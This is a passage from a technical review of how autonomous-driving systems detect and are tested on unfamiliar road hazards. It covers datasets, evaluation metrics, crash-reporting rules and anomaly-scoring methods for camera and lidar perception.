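Staged scenes contain only objects that somebody thought to include. For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead searched for unfamiliar objects in a million scenes from ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset. Their software grouped the lidar points above the ground into objects, then dropped any that were small, far away, labelled as background by a segmentation network, or recognised by an ordinary detector. People checked the roughly 10% of scenes that remained and kept 1,057. After 443 scenes from KITTI and nuScenes were added, the dataset contained 5,937 objects of 34 kinds.

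This search can discard the objects that a car is most likely to miss. For example, if the segmentation network mistook a grey slab for road, the software removed the slab too, and CODA included it only if an annotator noticed it in a scene kept for another reason. Most of the remaining objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which may also appear in a detector's training data. Only 9% of the scenes are at night.

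*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations, tests driving instead of detection. It contains 4,021 clips of up to 20 seconds, selected from the company's driving logs. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, an automatic search using rules and a language model that can interpret images kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it found, which left roughly 0.03% of the driving. Animals, furniture and other foreign objects are one of the dataset's three largest categories.

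The clips contain images from eight cameras but no lidar data. For each scene, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a driving model scores well if its planned path is close to a highly rated one. A poor score therefore does not show whether the model missed the hazard or detected it and planned badly. Tang, You and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, had to generate their own hazard descriptions before they could use the clips to train a model on hazards. The search for clips relied on labels from Waymo's software, so it may have missed hazards that the software missed, although staff picked some clips by hand.

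### Lidar test sets

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 sequences for *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. In 68 of them, the team placed the objects on a quiet road, with a spotter at each end watching for traffic. Only two sequences show objects that were already there, such as a bucket on a highway.

The researchers labelled objects up to 150 m away but scored only those within 50 m, because their main training data had no labels beyond that distance. With a half-second delay before braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling faster than about 83 km/h needs more than 50 m to stop, so the test does not cover the detection distances needed at motorway speeds. It also leaves out objects with fewer than about five lidar points, so it would exclude the cat in the earlier example, which returned about four points from 40 m away.

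Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, mixed real and synthetic data. They took 10,590 real scans from lidars with 32, 40 and 64 beams and added computer models of objects to some of them. The software turns and scales a model, places it on a flat surface and keeps only the points that the lidar's beams would hit. The object therefore hides whatever is behind it, as a real one would. The strength of each reflection is

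i = ρ cos θ / d²

where ρ is the reflectivity of the material, d the distance and θ the angle between the beam and a line at right angles to the surface. This formula describes a matt surface. A wet, shiny or transparent object can send most of the laser light elsewhere, so these sets cannot show how often such objects disappear from a real scan.

One version of each set has a single object on the road in about 40% of scans. The other has objects in about 60% of scans, sometimes several at once, and also places them on pavements and in car parks. Such objects are much rarer on real roads, so software that produces a tolerable number of false alarms per real object in these tests could produce far too many in ordinary driving.

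### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

Anomaly segmentation software scores each pixel or lidar point by how unfamiliar it is, then flags everything above a threshold. Researchers usually report three measures of how well the scores separate anomalous pixels from normal ones.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalous pixels caught against the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a pixel changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

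Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all levels of recall. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, so lower is better.

An FPR95 of 5% sounds good, but suppose an image has 2 million pixels, about as many as one in *Lost and Found*, and 2,000 of them belong to an unfamiliar object. The software then flags

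0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900 anomalous pixels

0.05 × 1,998,000 = 99,900 normal pixels

Only 1,900 of the 101,800 flagged pixels, or 1.9%, are flagged correctly. FPR95 would have to be about 0.1% for half of all flagged pixels to be correct.

AUROC can hide the same weakness. If the software scores every anomalous pixel above 99% of the normal pixels but below the other 1%, its AUROC is 99%. But that 1% amounts to 19,980 normal pixels that score higher than the object, so the average precision is only about 5%. Blum and colleagues therefore rejected measures based on the ROC curve and ranked methods by average precision, with FPR95 as a second measure. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar gap in real results, listing a method with an AUROC of 90.9% and an average precision of 6.9% on STU's validation data.

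Average precision also depends on how much of the scored area is anomalous. Random guessing would get about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, where the objects are large, but only 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. A score of 50% is therefore much more impressive on RoadObstacle21.

### Why a small object can vanish from the score

Suppose the 2,000 anomalous pixels belong to two objects, a mattress that covers 1,900 pixels and a brick that covers 100. Software that marks the whole mattress and none of the brick detects 95% of the anomalous pixels but misses one of the two objects. Its FPR95 would be the same even if the brick were undetectable.

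Object-level scores give the mattress and the brick equal weight. Chan and colleagues treat each connected patch of anomalous pixels as one object and count it as found if the overlap with the software's marking exceeds a threshold. They then calculate

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. With 7 objects found, 3 missed and 7 false alarms, F1 is 14/24, or 58%. They average the result over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

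The overlap measure is a modified intersection over union (IoU) that does not penalise one marked region for covering two neighbouring objects, which suits a car that treats a flock as one obstacle. If two sheep of equal size stand almost side by side and the software marks both as a single region, each sheep has an ordinary IoU of about 0.5 with that region, but nearly 1 on the modified measure.

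Counting pixels and counting obstacles can give very different impressions of the same method. The best method that Chan and colleagues tested on RoadObstacle21 had an FPR95 of 0.8%, but at the test's standard threshold it missed 136 of 388 obstacles, even under the loosest overlap rule.

Lidar tests often report several object-level scores, as *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does. Recall quality is the share of objects found, and segmentation quality is the average IoU of those objects. Unknown quality is the product of the two and does not account for false alarms. Panoptic quality does, because it uses F1 instead of recall. The method with an AUROC of 90.9% found 17.7% of the objects in STU's validation data. Its segmentation quality was 80%, so its unknown quality was 14.2%, but false alarms reduced its panoptic quality to 7.3%.

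AUROC and FPR95 do not suit detectors that draw boxes. Segmentation software scores every pixel, but a detector that misses an object draws no box and so gives no score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used OoDIS, a benchmark that tests whether software finds each unfamiliar object separately in images from RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes.

### Distance and time

Even an object-level score can count a detection as a success when it comes too late for the car to stop. The table shows how many pixels a box 50 cm wide and 40 cm high covers in an image from the *Lost and Found* camera, which has a focal length of 2,300 pixels. It also gives the highest speed from which a car could stop without hitting the box, assuming the same delay and braking as before.

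| Distance to the box | Pixels covered | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 106 | 123 km/h |
| 70 m | 216 | 101 km/h |
| 50 m | 423 | 83 km/h |
| 20 m | 2,645 | 49 km/h |
| 10 m | 10,580 | 32 km/h |

If a test has one image from each distance, software that detects the box only at 20 m and 10 m still detects 95% of the box's pixels. That is an excellent pixel score, but on a motorway a car using this software would hit the box at high speed.

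The share of images in which the software finds an object does not show whether it finds the object early enough for the car to stop. Suppose a car approaches a box at 100 km/h and takes ten images a second, or 36 images over the last 100 m. One detector finds the box in every second image from the start. Another misses it in the first 18 images and finds it in all the rest. Both succeed in half the images. The first gives the car enough time to stop, provided that the tracker can bridge the gaps. The second does not find the box until it is about 50 m away, which is too late to stop.

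A more useful test would record the distance at which the software first detects an object and keeps track of it, then compare that with the stopping distance. This requires continuous sequences like those in *Lost and Found* and STU, so web photographs can't be used.

### Track tests and simulation

A track test covers perception and everything that follows it, from the planner to the brakes. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, drives them towards soft replicas of a car, adult and child pedestrians, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. The replicas also imitate the radar reflections of real vehicles and people. Every laboratory uses the same designs, so results are comparable, but carmakers know the targets in advance and can tune their systems to them.

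Small changes to a familiar target can reveal weaknesses. In IIHS tests published in 2025, two of three cars usually hit a pedestrian dummy wearing reflective strips, which are meant to help drivers see people. IIHS has also added a motorcycle and a trailer to its tests of how cars respond to vehicles ahead, but for the trailer it assesses only the warning to the driver.

Track tests can also measure false alarms. The automatic emergency braking rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires that a car not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. Without such tests, a carmaker could improve its results by making the system brake for almost anything.

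Simulation allows far more variation, because a computer can simulate a crossing thousands of times with different speeds, lighting and animals. How much it reveals about perception depends on what it simulates. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, so they tested how the car would respond to a detected pedestrian, but not whether it would detect one.

Developers can avoid artificial images by feeding recorded sensor data into new software, as Uber did after the crash. But once the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have measured. Rendering the whole scene solves this, but the rendering needs realistic noise, glare and reflections. Developers can check its realism by recreating track tests in the simulator and comparing how far away the software detects the target in each.

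### What US crash reports include and omit

Vehicles on public roads encounter objects that nobody chose for a test. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it lists to report certain crashes when the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver then took over. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

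| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Air bag opens | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
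| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | Monthly in some cases |

Because only a person counts as a "vulnerable road user", a manufacturer does not have to report that a car using driver assistance hit a deer unless an air bag opens, someone dies or someone goes to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version of the reporting rules for no longer covering Level 2 crashes that qualified only because the car needed towing.

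The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA do not give a crash rate, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that manufacturers may never learn of some Level 2 crashes. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and some send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. A company whose cars send detailed data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars send little.

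Counts can be incomplete even with good data connections, as the limits in Tesla's data and labelling show. Still, the reports have led to investigations that owners' complaints did not. NHTSA listed nine incidents in the first stage of its inquiry into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. Seven came from these reports or the media, two from Tesla and none from complaints to the agency.

The most useful part of a report on a perception failure is often the written description, which can include whether the system detected the object. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep this description confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

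The order does not cover failures that end without a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter that NHTSA sent to developers of driverless cars in July 2026. The agency had documented several cases in which such cars drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. These failures may cause serious harm even without a collision, for example when a car drives past a flare and stops in front of a fire engine.

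### The rule of three

Suppose a company reports that its cars have never hit a mattress. How reassuring this is depends on how many mattresses they have met. If the system fails in a share p of encounters, the chance of no failures in N independent encounters is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This chance drops to 5% when pN is about 3. With no failures in N encounters, the data therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above

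3 / N

If a car found a mattress in its lane once every 2 million miles, a fleet would meet about 100 in 200 million driverless miles, roughly Waymo's total by August 2026. Even if the fleet avoided them all, its failure rate could still be 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the fleet would need to avoid 3,000 mattresses in a row, which would take 6 billion miles.

The rule assumes that the software stays the same. If an update changes how the system detects objects, earlier encounters are weaker evidence about the new version. It also assumes that the company knows how many mattresses its cars have encountered. If the system misses a flat object and the car drives over it without damage, the company may record neither a failure nor an encounter.

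With few trials, 3/N is too high and the exact formula is better. A car that stops in all five runs of a track test could still have a failure rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

Image tests have the same limit. Software that found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 could still miss 0.8% of similar obstacles. Because those obstacles are of only 31 kinds, it could also miss 9% of kinds, and even that figure holds only if the researchers drew the kinds at random from everything that ends up on roads.

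### Unknown hazards and ISO 21448

Some crashes happen even though nothing is broken. In Tempe, Uber's software followed its design, but the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It applies to both driver assistance and automated driving. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults.

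The SOTIF standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. An unknown unsafe scenario is one that developers have not identified and in which the system would behave dangerously. The standard is meant to help developers find such scenarios before they cause a crash. For Cruise, an articulated bus with its front half hidden was apparently one until the crash in March 2023 revealed the danger. The software update was meant to make the scenario safe.

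Developers must first describe what the system should do and where it will operate. They then look for weaknesses in the design, such as poor detection of crossing trailers, and for conditions that could expose them, such as a lorry turning at a junction. They either improve the system or restrict its use, and test it again in the scenarios they identified.

Developers cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of, so they need a different kind of evidence for unknown scenarios. They can drive long distances on representative roads, vary simulated scenes at random, and study crashes and near misses. They must argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria they set in advance, and keep watching for new hazards afterward.

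The standard does not prescribe one acceptable failure rate for every system. If a developer chooses a limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million miles, the rule of three requires 30 million miles without such a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. Those miles would show that dangerous scenarios are rare overall, but not that none remain or that the system handles any particular rare object well.

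The United States does not yet have a national performance standard for automated driving. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium in July 2026 to gather data for the first one.

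## Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

An anomaly score estimates how much a pixel, lidar point or box differs from what a network learned in training. The methods that need the least computation derive it from the label scores a classifier already produces. Others train the network on artificial strange objects, look for regions that match no known label, or measure how far an object is from the known classes. These scores measure unfamiliarity, not danger, so an odd shadow can score higher than a pedestrian.

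### Softmax probability and energy

The simplest method converts a classifier's scores into probabilities with softmax and treats the object as unfamiliar if the highest probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this probability can be useful for ranking images by familiarity even when it is misleadingly high. The paper's classifier for handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

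Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the highest probability with a quantity called energy:

E = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where z₁ to z_K are the scores for the K labels. Energy is low when at least one label has a high score, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar object. The table applies both methods to a classifier with the labels "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicycle".

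| Object | Label scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 4, 1, 1 | 91% | −4.1 |
| Strange object, weak evidence for every label | −6, −9, −9 | 91% | 5.9 |
| Strange object with one exaggerated feature | 8, 2, 2 | 99.5% | −8.0 |
| Familiar object that fits two labels equally | 4, 4, 1 | 49% | −4.7 |

Softmax cannot distinguish the first two objects, but their energies differ by 10. This is because the logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest score, and adding that score cancels out the strength of the evidence. Energy also does better on the last object, which could be a person pushing a bicycle. Softmax flags it as unfamiliar because the probability is split between two labels, but the object's energy is close to the car's. Both methods miss the object with the exaggerated feature, rating it as more familiar than the car.

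Liu and colleagues tested the two scores on small photographs, using a classifier trained on ten kinds of object. They set the threshold for each score to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average over six collections of unfamiliar pictures, softmax wrongly accepted 51% and energy 33%. Energy did worse than softmax on close-up pictures of textures, with an AUROC of 85% against 88%.

Road scenes are harder because the software has to score every pixel. On the Fishyscapes version of *Lost and Found*, Yan and Elger list an average precision of 6.0 out of 100 for the highest probability and 18.8 for the highest raw score, which is closely related to energy. False alarms typically occur along the edge between road and pavement, where two labels fit about equally well.

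A hazard that resembles a known class can be missed. Nekrasov and colleagues found that in one lidar scan, a network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with a high raw score, so the score did not mark the chair as unfamiliar.

### Training with artificial outliers

A method called outlier exposure adds pictures of unrelated things to the training data and penalises the network for treating them as familiar. In its original form, it pushes the probabilities for these pictures towards an even split across all labels, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. Liu and colleagues instead used it to open a gap in energy. Their penalties are

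max(0, E − m_in)² for a familiar example

max(0, m_out − E)² for an artificial outlier

where m_in and m_out are limits that the developer chooses. If m_in is −7 and m_out is −3, an outlier with an energy of −5 receives a penalty of 4, and training raises its energy. A familiar picture with an energy of −8 receives none. In the same test on small photographs, 3.3% of unfamiliar pictures slipped through after this training, compared with 8.5% after ordinary outlier exposure. The score takes no longer to calculate than before, because only the training has changed.

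For road scenes, researchers usually create training outliers by pasting cut-out objects into street images, so here too a network can learn to recognise the pasting. PEBAL, an energy method trained this way, scores an average precision of 92.1 on Fishyscapes Static, whose test objects are also pasted. Yan and Elger's method, which trains on no outliers, scores 65.4 there. On the real objects from *Lost and Found*, PEBAL scores 58.8 and their method scores up to 75.0.

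Training on pasted objects can also lead a network to equate "anomalous" with "has an unusual texture". Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) point out in *LARAD* that such a network may fail to flag a bin or a traffic cone standing in the lane, since both look normal beside the road. They therefore made training images by moving background objects onto the road within the same street scene, then removed implausible results by hand. In the more than 6,000 images that remained, the objects' texture is familiar and only their position is wrong.

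Adding these images raised LARAD's average precision from 92.1 to 94.1 on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 pictures separate from RoadAnomaly21. This modest gain may understate the benefit, because few of the set's objects are familiar things in the wrong place. LARAD took 73 ms per image on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Its false alarms included distant mountains and a carriage. Mu and colleagues attribute these errors to textures and layouts missing from the training scenes.

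### Regions that no known label explains

Scoring pixels one at a time tends to produce scattered specks. Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, instead proposes about 100 masks for an image, each covering one region, with a probability for every label. RbA, short for "rejected by all", treats a region as anomalous if it matches none of the known classes.

Maskomaly, which uses the same network without retraining it, shows how the calculation works. For each mask with a confident label, it computes

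1 − (how strongly the mask covers the pixel × the probability of its label)

and keeps the lowest result. If the road mask covers a pixel with a strength of 0.95 and is 98% likely to be road, the pixel scores 0.07. If a cardboard box lies there and the road mask covers it with a strength of only 0.10, the pixel scores 0.90. But if a "car" mask covers the box with a strength of 0.8 and a probability of 90%, the score drops to 0.28 and the box may pass as a car. Maskomaly then mixes in four masks that its developers had noticed responding to strange objects.

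On the Fishyscapes version of *Lost and Found*, RbA reaches an average precision of 61.0 without artificial outliers and 70.8 with them. According to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), mask methods still raise false alarms on normal regions that stand out visually, such as trees and sky.

One remedy is to find whole objects first and search for anomalous pixels only inside them. *OoDDINO* (2025) did this using the scores from an existing method, RPL, and cut the FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 from 0.6% to 0.06%. Mu and colleagues argue that running several large models in sequence like this is too slow for a car. They list a time of 277 ms per image for S2M, another method of this kind, although it was measured on an older graphics card than the one they used for their own method.

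### Distance from known classes

Before a network calculates label scores, it represents each pixel or object as a list of numbers called features. Objects of the same class usually have similar features, so developers can record where each class's features lie and measure how far a new object's features are from the nearest class. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists several measures, including the distance to the class centre and to the k-th nearest training example.

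The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely a class varies. Suppose cars average 10 on one feature and 2 on another, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the two features vary independently. An object at (13, 2) is 3 units from the average, which is one standard deviation. An object at (10, 4) is only 2 units away, but that is four standard deviations, so the method rates it as much less familiar.

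The method assumes that each class forms one compact cloud, but real classes often do not. A rare kind of lorry can lie far from the centre of its class and cause a false alarm, while a strange object can fall inside the cloud of a known class. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that such overlap caused its method's high false alarm rate. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, compared the Mahalanobis distance with the highest softmax probability. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher average precision on the Lost and Found test set (55.0 against 30.1) but a lower one on RoadAnomaly21 (20.0 against 28.0).

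### Looking for gaps in the road

Unfamiliar objects matter most when they are on the road, and the road is much easier to describe than every object that might be on it. Two methods from 2026 therefore find the road first, then look for places where it seems to be missing.

Yan and Elger's July paper starts from Maskomaly's scores. One of Mask2Former's masks consistently covers the road. The software outlines this mask, fills in the outline, and treats any hole in the mask as a candidate object. It crops each candidate and passes it to CLIP, the image-text model, with phrases for the 19 known classes. If CLIP assigns more than 80% confidence to one of these phrases, the anomaly score becomes 0.05; otherwise it becomes 0.99. A second version adds vague phrases for unknown objects to the list.

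The table shows results on the Fishyscapes version of *Lost and Found*, as listed by Yan and Elger and Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Basis of the score | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Label scores | 6.0 | 45.6% |
| Maskomaly | Masks | 17.2 | 35.7% |
| PEBAL | Energy, artificial outliers | 58.8 | 4.8% |
| RbA | Masks, artificial outliers | 70.8 | 6.3% |
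| Yan and Elger | Masks, road gaps | 67.4 | 11.2% |
| Yan and Elger, with vague phrases | Masks, road gaps | 75.0 | 11.2% |
| LARAD | Masks, artificial outliers | 77.8 | 11.6% |
| PixOOD | Features | 93.6 | 0.5% |

The large improvement over Maskomaly suggests that knowing where the road is helps a great deal with small objects, but the method's FPR95 is still more than twice PEBAL's. PixOOD, which works with features, is far ahead on both measures. But on RoadAnomaly21, where objects can be anywhere in the picture, Mu and colleagues list an average precision of 68.9 for PixOOD and 96.6 for LARAD.

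The CLIP check can also remove real hazards. If an overturned trailer resembles "a car" strongly enough, its score falls to 0.05 even though the road mask has a gap where the trailer is. The software also relies on mask number 20 being the road. Retraining the network might change which mask covers the road, so developers would have to check this again.

Varghese and colleagues, in September, used SAM 2, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a user points to. Their software gives it three points on the road ahead, two points near the top of the image to exclude, and a box around the bottom 70%. SAM 2 returns a road score z for each pixel, and the anomaly score is

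1 − 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Average precision on *Lost and Found* rose from 4.5 with one point to 24.5 with all five points, and to 71.1 with all five points and the box.

Many of the remaining false alarms were shadows, lane markings, manhole covers and the car's own bonnet. Most of these are flat, so the software estimates depth with a second model, Depth Anything V2, and compares the median depth of each candidate with that of a ring of road around it. If the two depths are almost identical, it drops the candidate. On SOS, a set of obstacle videos, removing small specks raised the object-level F1 score from 2.9 to 23.0, and the depth check raised it to 33.7.

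Both filters can discard real hazards. The first removes every candidate smaller than 200 pixels. With the *Lost and Found* camera, a box 50 cm wide and 40 cm high falls below that size beyond about 73 m, so the software would discard it until the car came closer. A car can stop within 73 m from speeds up to about 103 km/h. The second filter, the depth check, can remove a flat metal sheet or an oil spill along with the shadows. Varghese and colleagues argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous, which is true of most litter but less so of something that could puncture a tyre.

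On RoadObstacle21, the method's average precision was 51.3, compared with 30.7 for the best of the seven other methods tested, none of which trained on outliers. Methods that do train on outliers score far higher on the same test, including LARAD with 90.6. On RoadAnomaly21, the road-based method scored only 14.6. It ignores objects away from the road by design, so a deer on the verge would get no useful score until it stepped onto the road.

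### Artificial objects for box detectors

All these camera methods score pixels, but many driving systems draw boxes around objects. Scoring each box for unfamiliarity misses any object the detector didn't box. VOS, which creates artificial outliers among a detector's features instead of in its images, has this weakness. In March 2026, Ilyas and colleagues reported that VOS detected 2.9% of the unfamiliar objects in RoadObstacle21, while their own method, which paints artificial objects into training scenes, detected 85.2%.

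ChatGPT first suggested 90 kinds of objects that would be unusual in a street. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then painted these objects onto empty stretches of road or over existing cars and other objects. Grounding DINO, the detector that takes text prompts, checked the results and drew a tight box around each new object. The final set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial outliers, all given the same extra label. A detector trained on it needs no second network while driving, so the method should add almost no running time.

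The checking step was essential because the generator did not always produce the object requested. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, for example, it might paint another car. The software found 1,307 such cars and restored the originals. Without this correction, the detector would have been trained to treat some ordinary cars as anomalies, and its average precision for cars would have been 51.0 instead of 54.7.

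On the OoDIS benchmark, the best version for each test set had an average precision of 57.6 on RoadObstacle21, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The previous best method, which prompts a general detector with several phrases, had 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7. The version that found 474 objects in RoadObstacle21 also drew 471 wrong boxes, so a car that braked hard for every box would do so wrongly about half the time.

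Some of the 90 kinds of object also appear in the test sets, which could have inflated the results. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 overlapping kinds and trained again. The average precision of a standard detector fell by at most 1.5 points. A version based on Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on *Lost and Found*, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed 20 kinds that were in none of the tests. The loss therefore seems to come from less variety in the training data rather than from the absence of the test objects.

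The extra label lowered average precision over the known classes from 40.8 to 38.8, with larger losses for bicycles (35.8 to 32.3) and trailers (16.6 to 13.4). This is a poor tradeoff for a fleet that encounters trailers much more often than unusual objects such as wardrobes. Using a quarter of the artificial outliers kept most of the benefit, scoring 46.4 on RoadObstacle21 compared with 48.7 for the full set. It also reduced the known-class score by less than half a point.

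### Known classes in lidar data

Lidar data has no texture, so a network has to score unfamiliarity from shape and reflection strength. The camera methods transfer badly to lidar. On the STU validation data, RbA applied to a lidar network has an average precision of 1.6 and an FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible value.

Mosco and colleagues designed LIDO, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, specifically for lidar. One part of the network learns a typical set of features for each known class, called a prototype. It gives a point a high score s₁ if the point is far from every prototype and its label probabilities are spread out. The other part trains on known objects to produce features with a large magnitude, so that strange objects tend to produce small ones. The final score is

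s = ½ [s₁ + max(0, 1 − |f|²/r)]

where |f| is the magnitude of the point's features in the second part and r a limit that the developers set. With r = 5, a known point with |f|² = 6 adds nothing to the second term, while a strange point with |f|² = 1 adds 0.8. If s₁ is 0.3 for the strange point, its score is 0.55.

LIDO's average precision on the STU validation data was 27.5, four times that of the best earlier method in the comparison, an ensemble of three separately trained networks. On the test data, LIDO scored 15.0 and the ensemble 5.2. The test result is more reliable because Mosco and colleagues compared values of r on the validation data. LIDO processed a scan in 90 ms on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card, whereas the ensemble took at least 876 ms. But the ensemble did better on their own dataset based on nuScenes, whose lidar has only 32 beams.

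LIDO's average precision fell sharply with distance, from 44.1 for points 10 to 20 m away to 5.5 at 20 to 30 m and 0.2 at 30 to 40 m. A car that relied on it to find strange objects within 20 m could stop in time only at speeds up to about 49 km/h.

In November, *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added eight cameras to LIDO. The software divides the ground around the car into 25 cm squares. For each square that contains lidar points, it searches all the camera images for relevant evidence and uses that evidence to adjust the points' features. The adjustment is limited to 10% of the original features' magnitude. The software then scores the adjusted features with LIDO's formula.

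| Method on the STU validation data | Average precision | FPR95 | Time per scan on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5 | 34.9% | 31 ms |
| LIDO adapted to STU's ordinary scans | 30.0 | 12.9% | |
| Adapted LIDO with the extra layers but no images | 33.0 | 11.6% | |
| ReinSeg | 35.7 | 10.6% | 46 ms |

The camera images seem to play a smaller role in Zhang and colleagues' results than the decisive one the researchers describe. Over 90% of the drop in FPR95 came from adapting the lidar network to ordinary scans from STU's sensor. The images account for about 2.7 points of the 8.1-point gain in average precision. Average precision was still 35.0 when the researchers supplied images from a different part of the same drive.

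The 10% limit was necessary, because without it average precision fell to 18.4 and FPR95 rose to 77.8%. With the limit, the system outperformed the original LIDO even when all eight cameras went black.

An FPR95 of 10.6% still means many false alarms. The validation data contain 1,960 scans with an average of about 45 anomalous points each. To catch 95% of those points, ReinSeg also flags about 10,500 normal points per scan. Only about 1 in 250 flagged points is anomalous, so a planner could not brake for individual points at that threshold.

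### Why a threshold may not suit another city

The scores of ordinary objects shift when the surroundings or the sensor change. Suppose normal road pixels in one city have an average anomaly score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold of 0.50 flags 0.13% of them, or about 2,700 in an image of 2 million pixels. In a second city with cobbles and darker tarmac, the average rises to 0.30. The same threshold now flags 2.3%, or about 45,000 pixels. If developers raise it to 0.60, false alarms fall back to 0.13%, but the system misses strange objects that score 0.55.

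Common test scores hide this because none of them uses a threshold chosen in advance. A developer needs each test set's labels to find its FPR95 threshold, and average precision covers all thresholds. Software can therefore score well in both cities even if no single threshold works in both.

Direct evidence from driving is limited, but the lidar results fit this pattern. LIDO was trained on data from a 64-beam lidar, while STU used a 128-beam one. Mosco and colleagues had to tune r because of this difference, and average precision ranged from 18.9 to 27.5 depending on the value of r. Ilyas and colleagues found a related effect with cameras. Adding street images from the country and camera setup used for *Lost and Found* raised one detector's score on that set from 29.2 to 33.5. Outside driving, *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) found that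 the best thresholds for detecting anomalous sounds differed substantially between recording conditions, and proposed rescaling the scores to make them comparable.

A developer can reset the threshold without collecting examples of unfamiliar objects. Liu and colleagues chose theirs from familiar data alone, so a company could record ordinary traffic in a new city and set the threshold to flag an acceptable share of it. This would limit false alarms, but the company still wouldn't know how many hazards the new threshold misses.

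### What the car should do with a high score

The car has to vary its response to high scores, because braking hard for every one would make it stop for manhole covers and shadows, and ignoring them all would make the scores useless. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that many approaches leave open how to turn perception anomalies into graded responses in real time.

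The software first has to determine whether the object could matter. It can check whether the object is in or near the car's path, whether it has any height, and whether it is moving. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) similarly focuses on the information a car needs about an object, not only on whether the object is unfamiliar. Its examples are a dead animal on the road and something flying towards the car. Distant mountains can have a high anomaly score without requiring any response. The test counted the carriage that LARAD flagged as a false alarm, but a car should slow down for a carriage in its lane whatever the anomaly score.

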